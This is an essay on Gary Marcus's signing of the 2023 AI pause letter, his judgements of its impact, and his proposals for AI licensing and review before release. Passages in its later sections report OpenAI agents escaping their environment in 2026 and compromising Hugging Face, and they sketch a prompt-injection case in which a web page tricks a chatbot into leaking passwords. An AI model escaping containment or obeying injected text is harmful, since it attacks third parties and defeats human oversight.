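# Gary Marcus and the 2023 AI pause letter: why he signed, what he says it achieved, and what he has proposed since

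## The pause letter and Marcus's reasons for signing it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), commonly known as the pause letter, is an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released it two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the company's most capable model.

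Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, is a professor emeritus of cognitive science at New York University and the founder of Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber later bought. By 2023 he was best known as a critic of large language models (LLMs), the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. He thought LLMs were a long way from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. He also did not expect the laboratories to pause. He explained why he signed anyway in a few newsletter posts and interviews between late March and early June 2023.

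### What FLI asked for

FLI dated the letter 22 March 2023 and circulated it privately to collect signatures. Someone posted it on social media before the embargo ended, and it became public on 28 March. By that night it had more than 1,100 signatures, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

FLI's central request was that all AI laboratories immediately pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that any system following them was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Other AI research could continue,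 as could the use of models already on the market.

FLI also wanted developers to work with policymakers on a longer programme of governance:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarking and provenance systems, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
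- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that nobody could build all that in six months. It hoped a pause would create the political will to start.

Counts of the signatures differ widely. FLI's own page showed 31,810 in 2026, but Marcus wrote in early April 2023 that there were more than 50,000, and *Why They're Worried*, by two MIT students (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), gave the same figure some weeks later. False names may account for part of the gap. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the fake signatures included those of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist,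 Yann LeCun, and that FLI afterwards began to verify each new name. The larger number may be a raw count that was later reduced by checking, but this is a guess.

### Why a sceptic thought language models dangerous

On 28 March, hours before the letter became public, Marcus explained his fears in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He still considered LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, a description he shared with LeCun. His near-term worry was "Mediocre AI", unreliable software with a great many users and growing access to the outside world. He argued that the damage a system can do depends more on its access than on its intelligence, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He pointed to Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate other software, and to a report by Europol, the European police agency, on how criminals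 could use language models for phishing and fraud.

Marcus's alarm had risen from 6 to 9 on a ten-point scale in about a year, and in early April he attributed the rise mainly to people's conduct. In February, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had behaved wildly in a long conversation with a New York Times journalist. Marcus had been sure that Microsoft would withdraw it, but the company limited the length of conversations instead.

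In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, found this kind of position baffling. He listed Marcus among the signatories and asked them four questions. The sharpest was for people who had ridiculed GPT as unimpressive and now called it dangerous. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, he asked, shouldn't GPT-5 be smarter and therefore safer, and shouldn't the laboratories hurry?

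Marcus's posts suggest a reply. Shortly after the release, he listed "inherent unreliability" among the dangers of LLMs in *The Open Letter Controversy*, along with rapid deployment, corporate irresponsibility and the lack of regulation. If the unreliability is inherent, a bigger model isn't necessarily safer, and it may well reach more people. His position is therefore consistent, but it fits the pause letter rather badly. The harms he described come from releasing models and connecting them to other systems, while FLI asked for a halt to training. A laboratory could have complied fully with FLI's request and kept adding GPT-4 to every product it sold.

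### Speaking up without expecting a pause

When Marcus announced on 28 March that he had signed, he wrote that he had not helped draft the letter but supported its spirit, which he took to be caution until people better understood the risks and benefits. He did not discuss the chances of a pause. In early April, after heavy criticism, he explained more fully that his "real reason" for signing was that the time had come for people to speak up in a coordinated way. He had not thought the moratorium had any realistic chance.

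Marcus had not dropped the idea of a pause, though a signatory under attack has a motive to play down the letter's central request. On 5 April he told the radio journalist Meghan McCarty Carino (2023), in *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says*, that the letter's idea was to "take a little time", and he cited voluntary pauses in molecular biology, on cloning for example, as precedents. In the same interview he doubted that the companies would agree, so he seems to have wanted a pause without expecting one.

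Marcus's position was also a common one. Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions (about 26 per cent), and they interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenarios in the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anybody who signed would expect a pause, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Some hoped to give cautious developers cover for slowing down, while others wanted the attention of regulators or the public.

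Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge a very small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". They deliberately wrote to MIT people, who were more likely to reply, and a signatory with reservations may have had more to explain than one who simply agreed. The interviews also took place weeks after the letter's release, so hindsight could have shaped the respondents' answers as much as Marcus's. The study offers evidence that his reasoning was ordinary among early, expert signatories who were willing to talk, but no evidence about the tens of thousands of people who signed later.

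Readers who see a thousand names under a warning about "nonhuman minds" will tend to assume that a thousand people believe the warning, and an expert who signs what he does not believe gives them less reason to trust his next signature. Before the letter's release, a colleague asked Marcus whether it would create unjustified fears of imminent AGI. A reader who commented on *The Open Letter Controversy* thought signing had hurt Marcus himself, because his association with FLI had obscured the nuance of his position.

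Marcus replied to such critics that people should judge the letter by its content, not its sponsor, and that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones. The first point does not answer the complaint, which is about the content. The second is a better answer, as is the fact that he had published his disagreement with the AGI story before the letter was officially out. FLI told the press that it was content with partial agreement. But the list of signatories did not show their reservations, so Marcus was relying on people to read his newsletter as well.

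### A coalition instead of his own proposal

By the time Marcus saw the letter, FLI had finalised it and perhaps thirty prominent people had signed. In February, he and a Canadian member of parliament had proposed a temporary ban on wide deployment that would leave research alone (Marcus and Rempel Garner, *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*). He still preferred that proposal in April, but he neither pressed it nor criticised FLI's text in public, because he thought a coalition mattered more. He was particularly drawn by the names of Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who seemed to have no vested interest, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher with whom he had held a heated public debate in 2019.

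Marcus emphasized the coalition's breadth. He wrote in April that many signatories had nothing to do with the long-term-risk movement to which FLI belongs, and he gave six examples. Three are poor examples. FLI's staff had consulted Bengio and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, while writing the letter, and Daily Nous identified the third, Victoria Krakovna of the laboratory DeepMind, as a co-founder of FLI. The other three, who included the physicist John Hopfield and the software architect Grady Booch, support his point better.

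The people whose concerns were closest to Marcus's did not sign. The first footnote in FLI's letter began with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of language models. On 31 March its authors, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, opposed the letter through Gebru's research institute, DAIR. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, they argued that the harms of AI are already present and result from the actions of the people and corporations deploying it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted in *I also urge you to read this just-published message*, they described FLI as a longtermist organisation, one that gives great moral weight to the far future. They were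 not surprised that FLI had written such a letter, but they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it.

Marcus responded somewhat angrily. He called their conclusion reasonable and their cause legitimate, but accused them of treating exploitation as "the focus" when it should be "a focus", alongside misinformation and cybercrime. He argued that cancer researchers do not belittle people who work on car safety. He said critics of LLMs surely could not want anyone to build GPT-5, and that they had wasted a chance to say so.

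The charge of narrowness seems exaggerated, since DAIR's own summary puts transparency and accountability ahead of labour practices. Marcus also did not address the main obstacle, which is that people who blame the harm on companies, rather than on machines with minds of their own, cannot easily sign a letter about machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". McCarty Carino noted that many of the risks that worried Bender were Marcus's reasons for signing. Bender and Marcus disagreed over whether an alliance justified signing a letter whose framing neither of them accepted. By early April Marcus had concluded that a coalition "was not in the cards".

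### The flaws he accepted

In the same April post, Marcus named four faults in the letter: it was "too hypey" about the imminence of AGI, there was no obvious way to ensure compliance, China might go ahead anyway, and nobody knew how to apply "more powerful than GPT-4", since OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size. He had "held his nose" over the first and last when he signed.

FLI had published answers to most of this on 31 March. It argued that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could cover all runs above some threshold. That would work in principle, but FLI named no figure, and OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's architecture or training data that outsiders might have used to work one out. Margaret Mitchell, another *Stochastic Parrots* co-author, made the same complaint about the missing definition in Reuters' *AI experts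 disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI also thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Its answer on compliance was weaker. It said a public commitment by every laboratory would relieve each of them of competitive pressure. That is true, but it assumes a commitment that Marcus did not expect.

Marcus's critics objected most strongly to the letter's hype. Two days before Marcus's own radio interview, Bender told McCarty Carino (2023), in *Do we have an AI hype problem?*, that talk of AI taking over the world was "a large distraction and a sales technique", because a product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. She still agreed with some of FLI's policy ideas. Marcus granted that the letter was overblown but replied that this did not weaken the case for reining in systems already released. He did not address her point about sales.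 If she is right about that, the exaggeration helps the firms that the signatories hoped to restrain, and it is a much more serious flaw than he allowed.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, criticized the letter from the opposite side and also accused its authors of hype. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) argued that ChatGPT was already delivering value to hundreds of millions of users and that a pause would slow valuable innovation. He said six months would make little difference in the decades it would take to reach AGI. He also considered a pause unworkable unless governments imposed it, which he thought would harm competition and innovation even more.

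Marcus had already conceded most of the objection about workability. He answered the other objections by arguing that FLI wanted only a brief pause on one specific project with known risks, along with more research of other kinds, and that regulation can succeed, as with seat-belt laws, which have saved about 300,000 lives. This dispute reflects a disagreement about how valuable LLMs are. Someone who sees them as a detour in AI research would lose little by waiting six months for a larger one, but Ng saw them improving people's lives every day and so considered the delay a serious loss.

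### The statement he did not sign

A second appeal tested Marcus's reasoning two months later. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose worries Marcus had publicised in March. Bengio also signed. The statement offered an impressive coalition to anyone who mainly wanted one, and it didn't require anyone to define an awkward threshold or enforce a pause.

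Marcus signed the letter even though he was not very worried about human extinction. In an AFP interview, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023), he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough. He could imagine someone using AI to manipulate markets, the United States blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating into nuclear war. On extinction itself, he said he did not know. In the Taipei Times's copy of the interview, he also asked why people who believed in an existential risk were working on the technology at all.

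So there was a limit to what Marcus would sign to show solidarity. In March, the overstated warnings came with proposals for regulators, audits and liability for harm, most of which he already wanted. The Center for AI Safety's sentence contained only the kind of claim he had reluctantly accepted in March. That explanation is an inference from the two texts. Marcus's stated reason was that the extinction scenarios were vague.

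## Whether the letter worked: Marcus's verdicts and the record

Marcus did not expect a pause when he signed, so he did not consider the letter a failure when none happened. The letter can be judged by whether laboratories paused, whether lawmakers and the public took notice, or whether binding rules followed. Marcus has judged it by the last two. Even in September 2023, when the six months ran out and FLI asked him for a statement, he did not mention that nobody had paused.

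### Did any laboratory pause?

No laboratory announced a pause. Hurst observed in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, an article for Euronews, that more companies joined the race instead. Meta released its model Llama 2, and Anthropic released Claude 2. Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, announced his own AI company in July. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and so had not stopped.

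It is harder to say whether any laboratory went against FLI's request, which covered only the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" between late March and late September 2023. Llama 2 and Claude 2 were generally weaker than GPT-4, so their developers could have trained them without violating it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI complied with the letter. Marcus told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that the company had trained GPT-4 by August 2022. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He was correcting an early draft of the letter, which had claimed the opposite, and he did not present this as a pause. His remark also covered only a model named GPT-5. In November OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, which it described as more capable than GPT-4 and which had knowledge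 of events up to April 2023. Some of its training must therefore have happened after the letter came out, most likely within the six months the letter proposed for the pause. FLI never explained whether an improved version of GPT-4 would count as a more powerful system.

The case against Google is stronger. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini, and released the first versions in December. It reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it had run. Marcus told the Atlantic editor Beres, in *AI’s ‘Fog of War’*, that Gemini was "not arbitrarily better than GPT-4". But on a literal reading of FLI's wording, even a slightly stronger model would be a breach.

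Test results make a poor threshold for a ban on training because a developer can't know how a model will score until it has trained the model. Developers can plan in advance how much computation they will use, but that measure is unusable too because FLI gave no figure for it, and neither Google nor OpenAI published its totals. Google probably breached the request and OpenAI may have done so, but nobody outside the companies can tell for certain.

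A partial pause came in 2026, for a different reason. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### The plateau that did not last

In December 2023 Marcus told Beres that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, might have plateaued anyway, or be close to it. He argued that Google could have spent almost any sum on Gemini but had not decisively beaten GPT-4, probably because it did not know how. He also noted that there was no GPT-5 yet, despite obvious demand. This was a lot to infer from a single competitor's product nine months after GPT-4. Marcus did hedge, saying that he expected other kinds of AI to advance in fits and starts and that in fifteen years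 the technology of 2023 would look like an old flip phone.

Marcus felt vindicated in 2025. In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, he called the newly released GPT-5 "an immense disappointment" and recalled his warnings about diminishing returns. But in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios credited with major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work.

In August 2026, shortly before that release, Marcus discussed on a podcast from The American Prospect (2026) how chatbots had advanced by combining language models with symbolic AI, an older approach that works with explicit rules and facts. If that combination explains the gains, he could still be right about a narrower claim, that larger language models alone would have stalled. But in 2023 he was speaking of generative AI in general, which includes the improved products.

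Marcus's case for regulation did not depend on AI progress levelling off. In December 2024 he wrote in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns but "wouldn’t bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5 per cent chance that he was wrong was reason to start preparing immediately. By that reasoning, the later progress makes the lack of rules more worrying.

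### The attention it won

Marcus gave his earliest and most favourable verdict in early April 2023, when he wrote that the petition had worked "at some level" because Capitol Hill "pretty clearly got the message" that it could not wait forever. He gave no evidence for this, and the letter had not been public for long. He immediately added that in other ways he was more concerned than before.

Events in the following months supported Marcus's view that the letter drew attention. Hurst reported that it was cited at a US Senate hearing and that the European Parliament sent a formal reply. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* judged that by September the organisers had failed to get a pause but could be winning a longer fight to slow AI down. The article credited the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI.

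Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, since many feared being called "Luddite scaremongers". He said he was overwhelmed by the letter's success in starting that conversation.

In March FLI hoped that a pause would create the political will for regulation. By September Tegmark was counting the political interest as a success, even without a pause. Organisers who choose their measure of success afterwards deserve some suspicion, but Tegmark was not necessarily doing that. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that many early signatories had low expectations of a pause.

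Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, was less positive a year after the letter. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up. He praised President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act, but concluded that the technology had advanced faster than regulation. Tegmark would probably have agreed, since he had called the United States "totally the Wild West" in September. The two men differ mainly in emphasis, with Tegmark focusing on the public conversation and Aguirre on the companies' conduct.

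Marcus's verdict was closer to Aguirre's. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) includes statements from eight prominent signatories, five of whom welcomed the response of governments or the public. Stuart Russell, for example, compared humanity before the letter to someone who answers a warning from aliens with an out-of-office reply, and thought people had now returned and read the message. Marcus, however, saw "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

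The attention may also have done harm. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed. Hoffman had a commercial interest in continuing AI development, and any damage does not seem to have lasted. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that laboratories could not responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

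A more serious weakness is that, by Marcus's account, any attention Capitol Hill paid in April 2023 had faded two years later. On the second anniversary of his Senate testimony, Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, complained that officials who had once worried aloud about AI were now playing down its risks. He started from the May 2023 hearing and did not mention the pause letter.

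### Five claims from September 2023

Marcus's statement for FLI contains five checkable claims. He ended it by saying he was just as concerned as in March, "if not more so".

**"No new laws have passed."** This was true of the US Congress but not of the world. China's interim measures on generative AI came into force on 15 August 2023. They require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, but they exempt research that is not offered to the public. The measures bind companies, although ministries issued them and no legislature passed them. Aguirre told Axios that the Chinese approval process proved governments could slow the release of AI, though he acknowledged its implications for surveillance. It is odd that Marcus overlooked the example, because he too had wanted to restrict deployment and leave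 research alone.

The European Union was not yet an exception. Its parliament had backed the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, but negotiations over the final text continued. The Act became law in 2024, so the claim is now out of date. In May 2025, however, Marcus wrote that Congress had still failed to pass any meaningful AI regulation.

**No transparency about training data or architecture.** Marcus wrote that no major company had committed to being open about its training data, or to revealing enough about its models' design for others to reduce the risks. He had already said days after the letter's release that none of the top laboratories was remotely transparent, so he was reporting a lack of change. He was right about the data, but Meta was a partial exception on design, because it had published Llama 2's architecture and let outsiders download the model. In 2024 he told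 Hendrix that companies were still resisting requests for a list of what they had trained on, which could help to pay writers and artists. Since August 2025 EU law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. That is more than Marcus had in 2023 but much less than a full list, and the companies did not volunteer it.

Nobody had found a way to "keep large language models from making stuff up", and nobody has found a complete fix since. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Marcus was still arguing that enormous spending had failed to fix the models' errors. One of his supporting arguments is now out of date. He complained to Hendrix that a system which had invented a pet chicken for him, named Henrietta, could not look him up on Wikipedia or search the web. Chatbots now search the web routinely, which helps them check facts but doesn't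 prevent every invention.

There was no guarantee in 2023 that AI systems would behave ethically, and there is still none. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), Marcus said that "you can't really align" language models, meaning that developers cannot reliably make them act on human values. Pachocki wrote in 2026, Axios reported, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough. His statement carries more weight than Marcus's because it runs against his employer's interest. But a guarantee is a very high standard, and a system could become much safer without meeting it.

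Marcus wrote that bad actors were "starting to exploit" language models, a modest claim that could hardly have been false. Examples soon accumulated. *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate* (Marcus, 2024), an extract from his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, describes automated calls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. By 2025, he wrote that, by many accounts, scams using AI had exploded.

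His larger prediction about misuse has been less accurate. In June 2023 he told the Taipei Times (2023) that people who were better at spreading disinformation would win elections. Researchers who studied the 2024 elections found many AI fakes but little evidence that they had changed the results.

### How much credit the letter deserves

FLI said that in the six months after the letter, the EU strengthened its draft law, Congress held hearings, the White House called emergency meetings, and polls showed widespread concern. That timing does not show that the letter caused any of this.

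The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, told Hurst that the institute had argued from the beginning, when the latest version of GPT was GPT-3, for the Act to cover such systems. The letter may have helped an argument FLI had already been making for years. The Chinese government published its draft rules on 11 April 2023, two weeks after the letter, so officials had almost certainly begun work on them before it appeared.

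In the United States, the letter's effect is hard to separate from that of other events. Millions of people had been using ChatGPT since late 2022, GPT-4 had just come out, and by May Altman himself was asking Congress for regulation. The senators' citation of the letter shows it reached them, but they might well have held a hearing without it. Tegmark cited a survey in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but without a comparable survey from before the letter, nobody can tell how many minds it changed.

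The early interest did not reliably turn into law either. In September 2023 Aguirre was hopeful that US legislation would pass in 2024, but Congress passed no general AI law that year. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which Aguirre had listed as one of the successes. Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* reported that members of Congress proposed the "kill switch" in 2026 as details emerged of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. FLI had been asking since 2023 for governments to have the power to halt dangerous development, so the idea was already familiar, but the attack is a much more likely explanation for the timing.

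## Oversight agencies and safety review before release

Marcus set out most of his plans for regulating AI within eleven weeks of the pause letter's release, in an essay, two talks, a Senate hearing and a set of written answers. His central idea, which predated the letter, was that governments should check AI systems before wide release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks medicines. When he explained this to senators in June 2023, he linked to his February article proposing a temporary ban on wide deployment.

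### What he asked governments to build

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asking each witness for two or three specific reforms. Marcus first proposed a safety review before widespread deployment. If a company was going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He also called for a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and for public funding of research into more trustworthy AI.

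A week later, Marcus gave a slightly different list in *A very very brief history of AI so far*, his slides for the International Monetary Fund. He proposed a national agency in each country, an international agency, an FDA-like approval process for widespread deployment, government-backed audits after deployment, and a role for scientists throughout.

Marcus wanted the national agency to have Cabinet rank. He told Senator Richard Durbin that existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could deal with parts of the problem, but that the risks were so numerous and the field moved so fast that somebody should work on it full time. In December he told Beres that an agency could also act faster than legislators because it could adjust the rules without a new vote in both houses. He said the Senate was not designed to tell GPT-4 from GPT-5. He doubted that Washington was willing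 to create such an agency.

Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI. She feared that setting up an agency would delay action on present harms when existing regulators already had some of the powers they needed. When Senator Cory Booker questioned her, she agreed that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency as well.

Marcus was vaguer about the international agency. He and Anka Reuel, an AI researcher at Stanford, had proposed it in The Economist on 18 April 2023 as a neutral non-profit body that would bring together governments, companies, academics and civil society to look for technical and political solutions. The same month, in his TED talk *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) called for a global non-profit organisation to regulate the technology. Before the Senate he compared it to CERN, the European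 physics laboratory, but CERN does research and has no regulatory role. Altman compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. When Durbin asked how an international body would get authority over everyone involved in AI, Marcus said this was "probably over my pay grade". By December he was describing something more modest to Beres, with procedures for countries to share information and databases of incidents.

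### One chatbot, from safety case to recall

Marcus never described the whole procedure in one place, but the parts he described can be combined. Suppose a company wants to offer 100 million people a chatbot it has built, which can browse the web, write and run code, and order goods.

The company has few obligations while it tests the chatbot on a small scale for research. Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers of 13 June, suggested "simple registration" at this stage. Before a wide release, the company must submit a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Marcus told Senator Mazie Hirono that a developer seeking a licence should have to explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. For this chatbot, much of the argument would be about security. At the hearing, Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, an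 open-source program that gave language models access to the internet and to source code. He said it frightened him, and he wanted an outside agency to demand reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product.

Scientists from outside the company then examine the safety case, roughly as referees examine a journal article. They can ask for more data or further safeguards. If they find, for example, that a malicious web page can trick the chatbot into giving away a user's passwords, the company has to fix the fault and submit the case again.

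Late in the hearing, Marcus suggested that once the reviewers are satisfied, the company might start with a million users, or ten million, because a smaller release would reveal problems while there was still time to "close the barn doors". Drug developers similarly test a medicine on successively larger groups of patients. The chatbot also needs a watermark so that investigators can trace harmful output to its source.

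After the full release, auditors look for bias and misinformation, including bad medical advice. If they find that the chatbot recommends dangerous combinations of drugs, the agency can recall it. A recall is fairly simple when the chatbot runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can collect the copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Marcus did not discuss this problem at the hearing, even though Auto-GPT was open source.

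Marcus did not settle which systems need a review. His figures suggest a threshold somewhere between ten million and 100 million users, but Auto-GPT worried him because of what it could do, regardless of how many people used it. This difference mattered in 2026, when Anthropic made Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, available to about 50 companies. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that security concerns led the White House to oppose extending access to 120. Under a threshold based on the number of users, Anthropic could have released Mythos with only a registration form and no safety review.

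Altman had suggested setting the threshold by the computing power used in training or, preferably, by capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people or to help create new biological agents. Marcus moved closer to that view in December 2023, when he told Beres that regulators should concentrate on the most dangerous models and that a group of scientists should set the criterion and keep it up to date.

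He also did not say how much evidence would be enough. Researchers can test a medicine by checking whether patients with a particular disease recover more often when they take it. A general chatbot has no single purpose, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Hirono objected to regulating by use, pointing out to Montgomery that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. That range of uses is just as much a problem for reviewers who have to weigh a chatbot's benefits against its harms.

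In the June answers, Marcus admitted that he saw no immediate way to guarantee that chatbots would be safe for teenagers, and said an age limit was worth considering. No chatbot of the time could therefore have passed a review that required such a guarantee. He evidently had a weaker standard in mind, because he wrote of balancing risks and benefits, but he did not say how much harm was acceptable.

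Marcus told the senators that he was no expert on how agencies are structured, and he offered the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point for discussion. A witness can reasonably leave such details to the future agency. But companies would fight hardest over them, so the agreement he had from Altman and several senators on the outline meant less than it seemed that morning.

### Capture, competence and competition

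Senator Peter Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer the agency meant to control them. He feared rules that would look like action but change nothing, while burdening small companies so heavily that only big ones could comply. In his slides a week later, he called capture "the nightmare" and imagined a bleak future in which a few companies shut out all competition with regulation "of their own devising".

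Senator Josh Hawley thought American agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and he preferred to let people who had been harmed sue the companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade and that the law had gaps, such as mass-produced misinformation. He wanted to keep lawsuits as one tool among several. This is a fair answer to the idea that lawsuits could replace an agency, but it doesn't address Hawley's prediction that industry would come to control the agency.

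Marcus relied mainly on independent scientists to prevent regulatory capture. But unless the law provides otherwise, outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The US government's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have worked under voluntary agreements with the laboratories. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argued that their security evaluations might be rigorous but were "not independent of industry influence". Marcus's scheme would at least reverse this dependence, since a company that refused to hand over data would get no licence.

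Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had spent most of his career in law enforcement, was more worried about competence. He warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. Marcus agreed that an agency would need a lot of technical expertise but did not explain how a government could compete with the salaries at AI companies. Government capacity was still a concern in June 2026, when the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* argued that the administration's "gutting of agencies" undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

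Altman warned that regulation could slow American industry and let China get ahead, or crush start-ups and open-source projects. Marcus said he fully agreed. His scheme partly addresses these concerns by placing only light duties on small releases. When Blumenthal objected that foreign adversaries would not wait for a moratorium, Marcus distinguished research, which he said should continue to keep pace with rivals, from deployment "at really massive scale".

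The distinction between research and release is useful but incomplete, because companies fund research partly with the money they earn from releases. A long review would therefore slow research too, though less than a ban on training would. But China already requires a security assessment for some chatbots, so American firms would not have been the only ones facing a review.

Marcus also argued that common rules would suit the companies, which would not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries, or for Missouri and California. This probably exaggerates the burden, since a developer can often adapt one model to local rules without retraining it. The argument is also in tension with *Mayday* (Marcus, 2025), in which he urged Americans to oppose a White House plan to bar states from regulating AI. The two positions are compatible if he wanted one good national law and saw state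 laws as the best available substitute.

### The programme after the hearing

When *Taming Silicon Valley* came out in September 2024, Congress had created neither an agency nor a licence for AI. The book made review before release part of a longer programme that also covered data rights, privacy, transparency, liability, public education about AI, international governance and research into trustworthy systems. Marcus spent much of it describing how technology companies influence public opinion and policy, and he now asked readers to put pressure on their politicians. Regulatory capture, one of several dangers he had raised in his testimony, had become a large part of his explanation for why Congress had not acted.

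His September 2025 New York Times essay, *The Fever Dream of Imminent Superintelligence Is Finally Breaking*, was mainly about research. He argued that making models ever bigger was a flawed strategy scientifically, economically and politically, and that regulation needed rethinking along with the science.

In May 2026 Marcus returned to legislation in a Fortune article written with the management scholar Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques. They complained in the title that the United States had 1,200 AI bills but no good way to judge them. In 2023, by contrast, Marcus had complained that there were no laws.

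### What existed by late 2026

The European Union has come closest to Marcus's list. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a definite threshold of the kind that Marcus left to the scientists. A European AI Office supervises the developers, and a panel of independent experts can alert it to dangers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers and, if necessary, make them withdraw or recall a model. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the EU still lacks the review that Marcus put first.

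California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report when they release a new frontier model, and they must notify the state of critical safety incidents. They decide for themselves whether the model is safe enough. New York has also passed a law on frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state laws.

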